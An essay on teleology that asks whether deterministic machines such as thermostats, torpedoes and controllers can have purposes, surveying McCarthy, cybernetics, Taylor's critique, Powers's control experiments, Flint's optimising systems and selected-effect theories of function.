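# Teleology, Utility and Purpose in Mechanistic Accounts of Goal-Directed Systems

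## How can a deterministic machine have a purpose?

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. For example, the heart beats to circulate blood, and a bee wiggles its body to show other bees where to find pollen. People explain machines in the same way, although a machine does only what its parts and rules make it do. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what such explanations add to a full account of the parts and rules. Much of this disagreement arises even with a household thermostat.

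Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A mechanistic description gives its states and the rules for moving between them, and mentions no goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) gave the rule for a simple model that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Most owners would describe the same device by its purpose, saying that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. McCarthy also described it this way, ascribing to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

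McCarthy conceded that nobody needs beliefs and goals to understand a single thermostat, but he found them useful when the heating in his own house went wrong. The upstairs was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither thermostat was wrong; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. A mechanistic description of the house is just as complete with the valve stuck as with it free, and nothing in it counts as a fault. The stuck valve is a fault only relative to what the system is supposed to do. McCarthy made the same point about a thermostat with cut wires, which we want to call a broken control system and not just a collection of parts.

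McCarthy also considered the hardest case, a program whose complete listing we have. In principle, anyone could work out its behaviour by simulation, without mentioning goals. But the program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe, the simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and an ascribed goal may support general statements that no finite number of simulations would yield. It is also often quicker to find a bug by asking what false belief the program has. McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological, because they arise from limits on what we can know and compute. A sceptic could reply that if goals only help people who know too little, perhaps they are not features of the machine.

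### Efficient and final causes

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from Aristotle, who recognised four kinds of answer to the question "why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause and the shape is the formal cause. The efficient cause is the source of the change, which for Aristotle was the art of bronze-casting. The final cause is what the change is for. The artisan makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal for the sake of the finished statue. In the thermostat, the switch closing is the efficient cause of the boiler firing, and the warm room is the final cause, if there is one.

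Final causes in Aristotle's sense do not require a mind. He explained a statue by what it takes to make one, not by the beliefs and desires of a particular artisan, and he applied the same kind of explanation to nature, where nobody deliberates. He defended it with an argument from regularity. Rain may feed the corn or spoil the harvest, and either result is a coincidence. Aristotle thought it could not also be a coincidence that front teeth grow sharp for tearing and molars broad for grinding, because teeth regularly grow in a way that suits the animal, and coincidence does not explain a regularity. This is an argument to the best explanation, not a proof, so a better explanation can defeat it. Natural selection is the obvious rival explanation for teeth, and a thermostat's regular behavior can be explained by its manufacturer's design.

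The standard objection to final causes is that a future state cannot cause a present event. When a boiler is running in a room at 17 degrees, the room at 20 degrees does not exist yet, so it cannot be what makes the boiler run. The philosopher Ernest Nagel observed that people equate teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which he called a species of superstition. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes the remark as typical of why scientists avoid the word. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed four complaints about teleology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reproduces. They are that it involves backward causation, posits a special life-force, attributes the action of a mind where there is none, and is incompatible with mechanistic explanation.

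The timing objection has a good answer, which is that the cause of goal-directed behaviour must be something that already exists. The outcome cannot be the cause, because it may never occur. If someone leaves a window open on a cold night, the boiler may run until morning without the room ever reaching 20 degrees. Tugby makes the same point in *Teleology* with a knife, which has the function of cutting even if it never cuts. Spinoza gave the classic version of the answer in the *Ethics* (1677). He argued that to call habitation the final cause of a house is only to say that a man pictured the conveniences of home life and wanted to build a house, and that this desire "is really the efficient cause".

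Von Glasersfeld extended the answer to machines. People who jog for their health act on a belief, formed from past experience, that jogging improves health. A feedback device acts on the difference between what it senses and a reference value that someone has set, and its goal is "neither outside the mechanism, nor does it lie in the future". Candidates for the real cause of goal-directed behavior therefore include an error signal (in a thermostat, the gap between the set and measured temperatures) and a representation of the desired outcome. For organs such as the heart, another candidate is a history of selection. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive.

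This answers the objection that goals require backward causation, but it invites another objection, that goals are superfluous as causes. Error signals, representations and past selection are all efficient causes. A mechanistic description already includes the ones inside the machine, and a longer description could include the history too. Richard Taylor made roughly this criticism in 1950 of the 1943 paper in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose by feedback.

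### Deterministic computation

A deterministic system is one whose present state and inputs fix its next state. A deterministic computation therefore needs only two functions, one for the next state and one for the output:

- next state = *f*(state, input)
- output = *g*(state, input)

For the thermostat, the state is the position of the switch, the input is the room temperature, and the output is the signal to the boiler. The function *f* gives "closed" at 19 degrees or below, "open" at 21 or above, and the existing position anywhere in between. The machine needs a state because the temperature alone does not determine the output. At 20 degrees the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21. The supposed goal of 20 degrees does not appear in the rule and is only the midpoint of the two numbers that do.

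Much richer systems have the same form. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is in state 0 or 1. A cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1, a cell in state 1 stays there if two or three are, and every other cell becomes or remains 0. People have shown how to build universal computers out of such cells. McCarthy imagined robots made of them that knew the grid's physics and its starting position. Even these robots could not predict the future by simulating the grid, because any simulation they ran inside it would be slower than the grid itself. A general shortcut for prediction is also impossible, since a robot that had one could predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a robot competing with others would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to them, though he admitted he had no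 idea how to prove it. If he was right, the concept of a goal is still useful to anyone living in a deterministic world.

Often a machine's inner states matter less than how it responds to what it observes. A policy is the rule, fixed or probabilistic, that links what a system has observed to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to heat if the room was at 19 degrees more recently than at 21. This description leaves out the switch, so machines with different internal mechanisms can share the policy. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is less specific still, because it also fits a policy that switches at 19.5 and 20.5.

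### Levels of description

Computer engineers are used to this kind of layering. The physics of a transistor determines how it behaves in a circuit, transistors make up logic gates, and gates make up a processor that executes a set of instructions. Someone writing a compiler, which translates a programming language into those instructions, can ignore the gates.

Philosophers call the way lower-level facts fix higher-level ones supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* summarizes it as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". For example, two thermostats that match in every part and every state cannot differ in their policy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes a long-standing worry that supervenience may only indicate that one level determines another, and not be the determination itself. So even if goals never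 vary unless the mechanism does too, we still have to ask why this mechanism has this goal.

Although a mechanism fixes the policy, the same policy can arise from different mechanisms, such as a metal strip that bends as it warms or an electronic sensor wired to a chip. This is called multiple realisability, and mousetraps are another example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, it is a main reason why philosophers wanted a relation between levels weaker than identity or definition. McCarthy had it in mind when he wrote that, across the class of possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs have "greater constancy than the mechanisms".

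The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an argument about explanation that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn based on multiple realisability. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1, because 911 is the emergency number and the pedestrian wants help. A physiological account would link one way of having learned the number to one way of noticing the crash and one sequence of muscle contractions. It would leave out the generalisation that also covers people who do the same thing with different nerves and movements.

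David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied to the argument from multiple realisability that reductions can proceed one domain at a time. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it is something different in a solid and different again in a plasma, yet philosophers of science treat it as a textbook case of reduction. This reply seems right, though limited. Multiple realisability shows that "keeping the room at 20 degrees" does not name any one mechanism, but not that a particular thermostat has anything beyond its mechanism.

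A system's goals also determine its behavior less completely than a program's instructions do. A programmer can work out a program's result without thinking about gates, because the program's own variables determine it. McCarthy noted that this kind of reasoning fails when we ascribe mental structure to people or goals to a society, because the higher-level account is always incomplete even if the machinery below is fully determinate. It fails for the thermostat too, since knowing that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees does not tell you whether the heat is on when the room is at 20.

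### What "merely a redescription" can mean

A redescription is a second account of what a mechanistic description already covers. People who say that a machine's purpose is "merely" a redescription may mean different things, and these claims would need different evidence to support them.

They may mean that talk of goals only relabels the mechanism. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" would then be a shorter and friendlier way to state the switching rule, and would add nothing to it. If all talk of goals is like this, then goals explain nothing and we ascribe them only for convenience. Ernest Nagel's view is similar but milder. Tugby reads him as holding that goal-talk is legitimate but in principle dispensable, because mechanistic terms can replace it. A term can be dispensable in that sense and still refer to something real, as "temperature" does.

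Or they may mean a real pattern that many mechanisms share. If a chip replaces the metal strip, the room will probably still return to about 20 degrees after someone shuts the window. A person who had studied only how the strip bends would have no reason to expect this of the chip. Accounts that treat purpose as a kind of behaviour follow from this reading. So do Daniel Dennett's intentional stance (predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent) and the use of a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, to summarise choices.

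A third possibility is that "purpose" names one part of the mechanism, an inner state that represents a goal. A utility function is then a quantity that the machine itself computes. For example, a digital thermostat stores the number 20 and checks each reading against it, while a sealed thermostat has a strip that the factory shaped to snap at 19 and 21 degrees. The two have the same policy, but only in the digital model can an engineer point to the component that holds the goal, overwrite it with 17 and watch the room cool. Good evidence that a machine's behavior fits a goal-directed pattern is therefore not enough to show that the machine contains a part that represents the goal.

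Some philosophers think a machine's purpose depends on more than what is inside it now. A perfect forger could copy an El Greco molecule for molecule, and the copy would still be a forgery because El Greco did not paint it. Purposes may depend on history in the same way. If lightning fused scrap metal into an exact duplicate of a thermostat, the duplicate would switch at the same temperatures, but nobody would have made it to keep a room warm. Larry Wright captures the idea by saying that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Accounts of purpose as the product of design, selection or self-maintenance follow from the view that purpose depends on more than the machine's present contents. So does a recent proposal by Daniel McShea and colleagues that larger surrounding fields direct a system's behaviour, as a gradient of gene expression directs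 the cells of an embryo.

Others deny that purpose reduces to anything else, inside or outside the machine. Tugby defends a version in which things have powers, which are present properties directed at outcomes that may never occur. This implies that teleology is real and that a purely mechanistic description leaves something out. The view easily accounts for the unused knife, but it is harder to see what it adds for the thermostat, because the switching rule already includes the disposition to close the switch at 19 degrees.

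## Purpose as a kind of behaviour: feedback and persistence

If "trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" describes a pattern that many mechanisms share, an observer should be able to recognise it without opening the thermostat. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, was an influential attempt to define this pattern. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between a current state and an intended one. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

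### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour very broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They proposed to study it through the object's output (the changes it produces around it) and its input (the outside events that change it), and to leave its internal structure aside. They then divided behaviour four times:

- Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy, and passive when it does not. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy that carries the bird stays in the air.
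- Active behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological when signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before the snake's eyes could redirect it.
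- Teleological behaviour is predictive when it allows for where the target is going. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee two paths.

Not every machine counts as purposeful under this scheme. People design roulette wheels to be purposeless. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but someone can fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. The scheme does count a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful.

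"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, yet it calls a torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful. These claims conflict. Someone could interpret a clock as directed towards noon, when its two hands reach a definite correlation in space and time, and under the definition that would make the clock purposeful. An intrinsic purpose would not depend on anyone's interpretation. The paper partly acknowledges the problem, conceding that its definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept by appeal to voluntary action. It argues that a person who decides to take a drink selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and that this purpose is a physiological fact. That may be true of people, but it is a claim about what happens inside them, which the paper's method had set aside,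 and it gives no reason to ascribe a purpose to a torpedo.

Negative feedback is a better basis for calling a purpose intrinsic. In negative feedback, an object's distance from its goal (its error) controls its behaviour so as to reduce the error. A machine that cannot detect light will hit a lamp if someone aims it at the lamp and the lamp stays put. A machine that steers by the light will hit it too, but if someone moves the lamp, only this second machine will turn. This difference does not depend on how anyone interprets the two machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues accordingly reserved "teleological" for error-controlled behaviour, and added that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. They were less consistent about purpose in general, writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, although the snake's strike is purposeful and does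 not use it.

Engineers had used negative feedback long before 1943. *The Engineering of Purpose* starts its history with a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock needed a vessel of water at a constant level, which Ktesibios maintained with a float that opened a valve as the water fell and closed it as the water rose, much as in a modern toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 used feedback to regulate the speed of a steam engine. The new step in 1943 was to apply one analysis to servomechanisms, animals and deliberate human action.

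### Correcting an error step by step

A feedback loop can be very simple. Suppose a quantity starts at 10, the goal is 20, and at each step the loop corrects a fraction *k* of the error:

new value = old value + *k* × (20 − old value)

| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 32 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 37.28 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the error halves each time. Any *k* between 0 and 2 brings the value to the goal in the end, although it overshoots on the way if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 2, the value alternates between 10 and 30 forever. With *k* = 2.2, the multiplier is −1.2, so the value swings from one side of 20 to the other and the error grows by a fifth each time. A negative *k* gives positive feedback, which pushes the value away from 20.

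Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised this kind of failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the glass swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They found this so similar to a machine with badly damped feedback that they proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

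A strong controller is more prone to overshoot than a weak one. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) applied control engineering to psychology and calculated how gradually a strong controller must act. He measured strength by loop gain, the size of the correction produced by a deviation of one unit, and estimated a gain of at least 30 in the correcting direction for people doing a tracking task. A loop that applied such a correction all at once would run out of control, so it must apply only a fraction of the correction at each step. For a gain of 30, the best fraction is 1/31, which removes the error in one step, and endless oscillation begins at 2/31. These values correspond to *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 in the simple loop.

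The runaway loop is a problem for the view that purpose is a tendency to reach an outcome. With *k* = 2.2, every correction points towards 20, but the value still ends up further away. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that badly damped feedback turns positive at certain frequencies, so strictly by their definition the patient's swings are not teleological. Yet they described the patient as having a purpose and failing to fulfil it. This description is natural, but it depends on knowing what the patient agreed to do as well as the path of the glass.

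### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to nearly every term in the paper. He observed that its definition of behaviour covers a static object with other things moving around it, so a signpost in traffic would count as behaving. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation", the key word in its account of a goal. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A bullet fired at random ends up in a definite spatial relation to the wall it hits, so on this reading the gun reaches a goal just as the torpedo does.

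Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Feedback partly answers this doubt. A torpedo that steers by sound corrects its course towards the source, and an engineer can establish this without knowing the navy's purpose. But the goal identified this way is to reach the source of the sound, not to sink the ship, and the torpedo will chase a floating decoy that makes the right noise. We can say that it has gone wrong only by appealing to what its makers wanted.

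Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to everything in the paper and had not said what he took purpose to be. Their best argument was an example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it has a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls.

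In a rejoinder Taylor conceded that he had offered no account of purpose himself, denied that this weakened his criticisms, and gave one based on desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly. If a chair gives way when someone sits down, Taylor would say that the sitter believed it was sound, even without ever having thought about it. Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was old. Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own provisional definition was closer to Taylor's, since it made purpose depend on whether an action agrees with what the agent expects.

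The two sides could agree on every movement of the car, but they disagreed about whether its movements are all that matters. Taylor held that the human driver wants to hit the man and believes that turning the wheel will do it, and that whether the automatic car has any such states is a further question. Hans Jonas later made a related complaint, that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. The example of the two cars favours Rosenblueth and Wiener because it stipulates that the cars behave alike. If the man climbs a wall, a human driver may get out and follow or come back the next day, whereas the automatic car will probably stop. A defender of the behavioural approach can accept this and say that the human driver's behaviour shows purpose over a wider range of obstacles. Later accounts took up this idea of range.

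Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, noted that the critics had objected to the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

### Goals that do not exist

The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object and requires signals from the goal, so it excludes purposeful searches for things that are not there. For example, someone might search a coat for keys that fell into a river last week. The search is clearly purposeful, but the keys send no signals to guide the hand, and the search never ends in a definite correlation with them. Israel Scheffler was among the philosophers who raised this objection. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot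 define goal-directedness.

The thermostat in a room with an open window is easier to handle, because the error signal it responds to exists even if the room never warms up. We could treat the key search the same way, by saying that the searcher has some idea of what keys feel like and compares each object in the coat with it. This works, but it puts the goal inside the searcher, when the aim was to find purpose in behaviour.

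Someone who wants to explain goals by behaviour alone can appeal to what the searcher would have done in other circumstances. If the keys had been in the coat, the search would have stopped when the searcher found them. But it would also have stopped if the phone had rung, or if the searcher had found a note saying that the keys were gone. We need some reason to treat the keys as the goal and the phone call as an interruption. Okasha allows that hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to drop the restriction to behaviour and appeal directly to internal factors. The key search supports him, since the most obvious difference between finding the keys and answering the phone is that the person wanted to find the keys.

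### The ball in the bowl

A definition of goal-directed behaviour should also exclude things that merely settle down, such as the usual test case, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The ball's behaviour closely resembles feedback, and SERC's teaching page *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006) links negative feedback to stable equilibrium, which it illustrates with such a ball. If syrup fills the bowl, a ball near the bottom creeps back by a roughly fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each interval. This is the rule with *k* = 0.5, so we cannot tell a controller from a ball in syrup by the equation alone.

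The 1943 classification correctly excludes the ball, but for a poor reason. The ball's behaviour counts as passive because the ball supplies no energy. A soaring vulture is passive by the same test, so its flight cannot count as purposeful even when it is searching for a carcass.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same goal under varied circumstances and by different causal chains. This explains well why goals are useful for prediction. If we know from experience that a cat gets home from most parts of the village, we can expect it home by evening without knowing which route it will take. But the ball's behaviour is also plastic, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and by many paths, so plasticity alone doesn't exclude it from goal-directed behaviour.

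Gerd Sommerhoff had already proposed a stricter condition, which he called directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). A gun that tracks an aircraft is an example. The aircraft's present course affects both where the aircraft will be and where the gun will point. A different course would have changed both, but over some range of courses they would still have matched closely enough for a hit. The gun's aim and the aircraft's position are then directively correlated, with the hit as the goal. Sommerhoff also required the two to be independent, in the sense that the laws of nature allow any aim to occur with any position, so that they match only because of the gun's mechanism.

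This condition is meant to exclude the ball in the bowl, because its displacement and the force that pushes it back cannot vary independently. Gravity and the slope fix the force at each point on the side of the bowl, so a ball displaced by three centimetres cannot experience the force that acts on it at five. In a heating system, the room can be cold while the boiler is off, for example when the thermostat is broken.

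Okasha reports that Ernest Nagel combined these ideas by requiring plasticity, persistence and a version of Sommerhoff's independence condition, which Nagel called "orthogonality". A persistent system makes internal adjustments that keep it heading for the goal despite disturbances. Nagel's main example was the way the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. This example meets the independence condition because the amount of water in the blood and the rate at which the kidneys remove it can vary separately, as they do in kidney disease.

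Okasha finds the independence condition somewhat obscure, and it seems to depend on what we agree to hold fixed. Given the thermostat's wiring, the boiler's state follows from the history of the temperature as strictly as the force on the ball follows from its position. We count boiler and temperature as independent because we can imagine cutting the wires. But we can also imagine a potter making the bowl steeper, which would change the force on the ball at a given position. A defender of Nagel has to explain why cutting the wires is allowed and reshaping the bowl is not, which is hard to do without already assuming that only the wires are part of a control system.

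Okasha concludes that no version of these theories can exclude the ball, pick out a single goal, and also allow for goals that are missed or do not exist. He adds that persistence describes human purposes poorly, because people often change their minds or give up, and we still say that they had a goal. He thinks that either the processes we call goal-directed all have an inner representation of their goal, or we are projecting goals onto them.

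### Guidance by a larger field

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, keep persistence and plasticity but explain them differently. In ordinary mechanical explanation, things of about the same size push on one another, as billiard balls do. On their view, a goal-directed entity is a small thing guided by the large structure, or field, that contains it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves in the sound field of a ship. The field is present wherever the torpedo strays, so it can redirect the torpedo after a disturbance, which explains its persistence. The torpedo is also plastic because it can enter the field at any point.

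McShea and Babcock give the example of a dung beetle, which needs to roll its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles steal it, and uses the Milky Way to keep its course over rough ground. In another of their examples, a modern watch is goal-directed because it corrects itself using signals from a phone, which gets its own signals from a cell tower. An old mechanical watch is not goal-directed, because nothing corrects it when it runs slow. McShea and Babcock accept that all of this is physical, and deny only that the parts inside the beetle or the watch explain it by themselves, since those parts hold no information about which way is straight or what time it is.

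They treat the ball as goal-directed to a very small degree because it moves persistently and plastically under a gravitational field. The degree depends on how many levels of guidance are nested and how many such hierarchies run in parallel. The ball has one level, while the beetle has many, with separate systems for steering, smell, growth and repair. Including the ball is less absurd than it sounds if the theory can also explain why the beetle is so different, and this explanation at least relies on levels and hierarchies that biologists could count.

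The harder problem is that a field does not determine which way a thing will move in it. A plant's shoot grows up and its root grows down in the same gravitational field. An engineer could cross two wires in a torpedo that steers towards a ship's noise and make it steer away. McShea and Babcock are right that the sound carries the information about where the ship is, but the torpedo's wiring makes the ship a target rather than a hazard. They could reply that the wiring belongs to a deeper level of the hierarchy, but then the outer field explains how the torpedo finds its goal, not why it has that goal. The theory also does not easily explain a search for something absent, since an absent ship makes no sound for the torpedo to follow.

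### Disturbing a variable to see whether the system restores it

Control theorists have turned the behavioural idea into an experiment. The experimenter chooses a variable that the system might be controlling, pushes on it gently, and compares how far it moves with how far it would move if the system did not counteract the push. If the variable moves much less than that because of the system's actions, the system is probably controlling it.

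Powers ran such tests with people at a screen. A practised subject moved a stick to keep a bar of light, the cursor, level with a row of dots. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a disturbance, a slowly varying random number that the subject could not see. The cursor stayed within about 2 per cent of full scale, and the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between disturbance and stick was normally above 0.99, although the subject could detect the disturbance only through the cursor, whose correlation with the stick was below 0.1.

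A little algebra explains this. Let *r* be the position at which the person wants the cursor, and *G* the strength with which the hand responds to a deviation:

- cursor = stick + disturbance
- stick = *r* − *G* × (cursor − *r*)

Substituting one equation into the other gives:

- cursor = *r* + disturbance / (1 + *G*)
- stick = *r* − disturbance × *G* / (1 + *G*)

With *G* = 30, the cursor moves by 1/31 of the disturbance, about 3 per cent, and the hand cancels the rest. As *G* grows, the equation for the stick approaches *r* − disturbance, and *G* drops out. Powers derived the same result for nonlinear relations. If the loop is strong and stable, anyone can therefore predict the hand closely from *r* and the disturbance, without knowing anything about the nerves and muscles between eye and hand. This is good evidence that a goal can be a real pattern that many mechanisms share, and not just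 another name for one of them.

Powers changed the program so that a given movement of the stick shifted the cursor by different amounts in different parts of the screen. Most subjects did not notice the change, and their hand movements followed the inverse of the new rule. An experimenter who plotted hand movement against disturbance would have found a neat curve and probably taken it for a fact about the person, although the program had determined its shape. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. It also means that we can infer little about a mechanism from its success at control.

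The test can distinguish goals that look the same to an observer. In another experiment, the screen held four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick pushed the first and third one way and the second and fourth the other way. A subject chose one cursor and held it still. The stick moved all four, but only the chosen one was steadier than expected from the disturbances and the stick's movements. Powers then covered cursors with cardboard. Subjects lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered, but covering the others made no difference. When he asked subjects to control something other than a single cursor, most worked out that they could keep two cursors level, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 such possibilities, but a person could control only one at a time, and watching the stick alone would not show which.

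The same reasoning extends to animals. Powers treated a rat that presses a lever for food as controlling its rate of food. Suppose the rat keeps the rate at 4 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses. It should press 40 times a minute, slow to 30 if the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, and stop if the experimenter adds 4. Powers reported that lever-pressing does stop when free food alone supplies the usual rate. Such tests identify the variable that the animal controls, which need not be the one that matters to its survival. In an example of Larry Wright's that Okasha discusses, some plankton change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they are responding to light, but the benefit is probably something that goes with dim light, such as safety from predators.

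A ball in a bowl passes half of Powers's test. If someone blows on it steadily, it shifts a little and stays there, then rolls back when the blowing stops. On a flat table it would have rolled away. But Powers also required that the system sense the variable, and the ball has no sensor that an experimenter could block. His test therefore excludes the ball, but only by adding a condition about how the restoring works, as well as whether it happens. He also identified a living system's purpose with its reference signal, an internal setting that we observe only indirectly, through the state the system prefers. On that view, behaviour is evidence for a purpose rather than the purpose itself. A search for lost keys remains difficult to test, because the experimenter cannot disturb keys that are missing.

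### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* returns to a purely behavioural definition and applies it to whole systems, such as a team of builders together with their bricks. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. Dynamical systems theorists would call the target set an attractor.

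One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable. Builders also recover if somebody removes a wall overnight. Colliding billiard balls do not recover from a disturbance, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not recover either, and stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

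Like McShea and Babcock, Flint accepts that a ball in a valley qualifies and then grades it, but Flint grades it by how much disturbance the system can absorb. The ball recovers from changes to its position and speed, but not from a barrier across the slope. If the system also includes a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, it can deal with the barrier too, because the robot will lift the ball over. Flint also asks how easily a small change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball to the top of the hill, whereas no microscopic change would make the ball roll there. A tree lies in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

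The definition requires the target set to be small, but whether it is small depends on the variables used to describe the system, which the definition does not specify. Flint denies that the universe is an optimising system as it runs down towards maximum disorder, arguing that nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target is not small. But similar reasoning seems to exclude the ball in the valley. When the ball comes to rest, friction has turned its energy into heat in the air and the ground. Nearly all the microscopic arrangements of ball, air and ground with that total energy have the ball at or very near the bottom. The target is small only if we describe the system by the ball's position and ignore the molecules. That description is sensible, but someone who chose other variables could get a different answer about the same system.

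## Purpose as the product of selection, design or self-maintenance

A torpedo that chases a noisy decoy has gone wrong only because engineers built it to sink ships. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that a system's purpose depends on its origin. Others think it depends on what keeps the system in existence. On either view, two identical mechanisms can differ in purpose. For example, a pump inside a body that depends on it may have a purpose that an identical pump on a laboratory bench lacks.

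### Teleonomy

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. They feared that the second sentence would commit them to final causes that pull the turtle up the beach. Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe what such systems do without implying final causes.

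The term "teleonomy" does not explain why turtles are end-directed. Ernst Mayr adopted it but restricted it to systems that run on a program of coded information. In his example, saying that the wood thrush migrates in autumn "and thereby escapes" bad weather leaves open why it migrates, while saying that it migrates "in order to escape" implies that a program governs the migration. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains that natural selection "writes" this genetic program over many generations, and each organism "reads" it as it develops. Mayr denied that evolution itself has a goal, because biologists had found no evidence that lineages seek one.

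A genetic program is a present cause, so Mayr's account involves no backward causation. But the program alone does not determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a mutation sends one thrush north in autumn. It still follows its program as faithfully as any other thrush. Thrushes migrate today only because their ancestors flew south and survived the winter, and the standard by which we call the mutant's program faulty comes more from this history of selection than from the program itself.

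### Wright's formula and selected effects

In a 1973 article, Larry Wright defined the function of X as a result of X's being there that also explains why X is there, which makes history part of the definition. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why the heart is there, because the noise did not help hearts to spread. Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article decisively reoriented the debate, and that much of the later literature refines his idea.

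The formula covers design as well as evolution. *"Why" Functions* (1987) points out that an item can be there because of a consequence if something selected it from several options for having that consequence. Natural selection does this with hearts, and a customer does it with thermostats.

To avoid backward causation, *The Strangeness of Functions* introduces the idea that functions are selected effects. A trait's selected effect is one that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now. Your heart existed before its first beat, so the pumping of your ancestors' hearts, rather than its own, explains why it is there.

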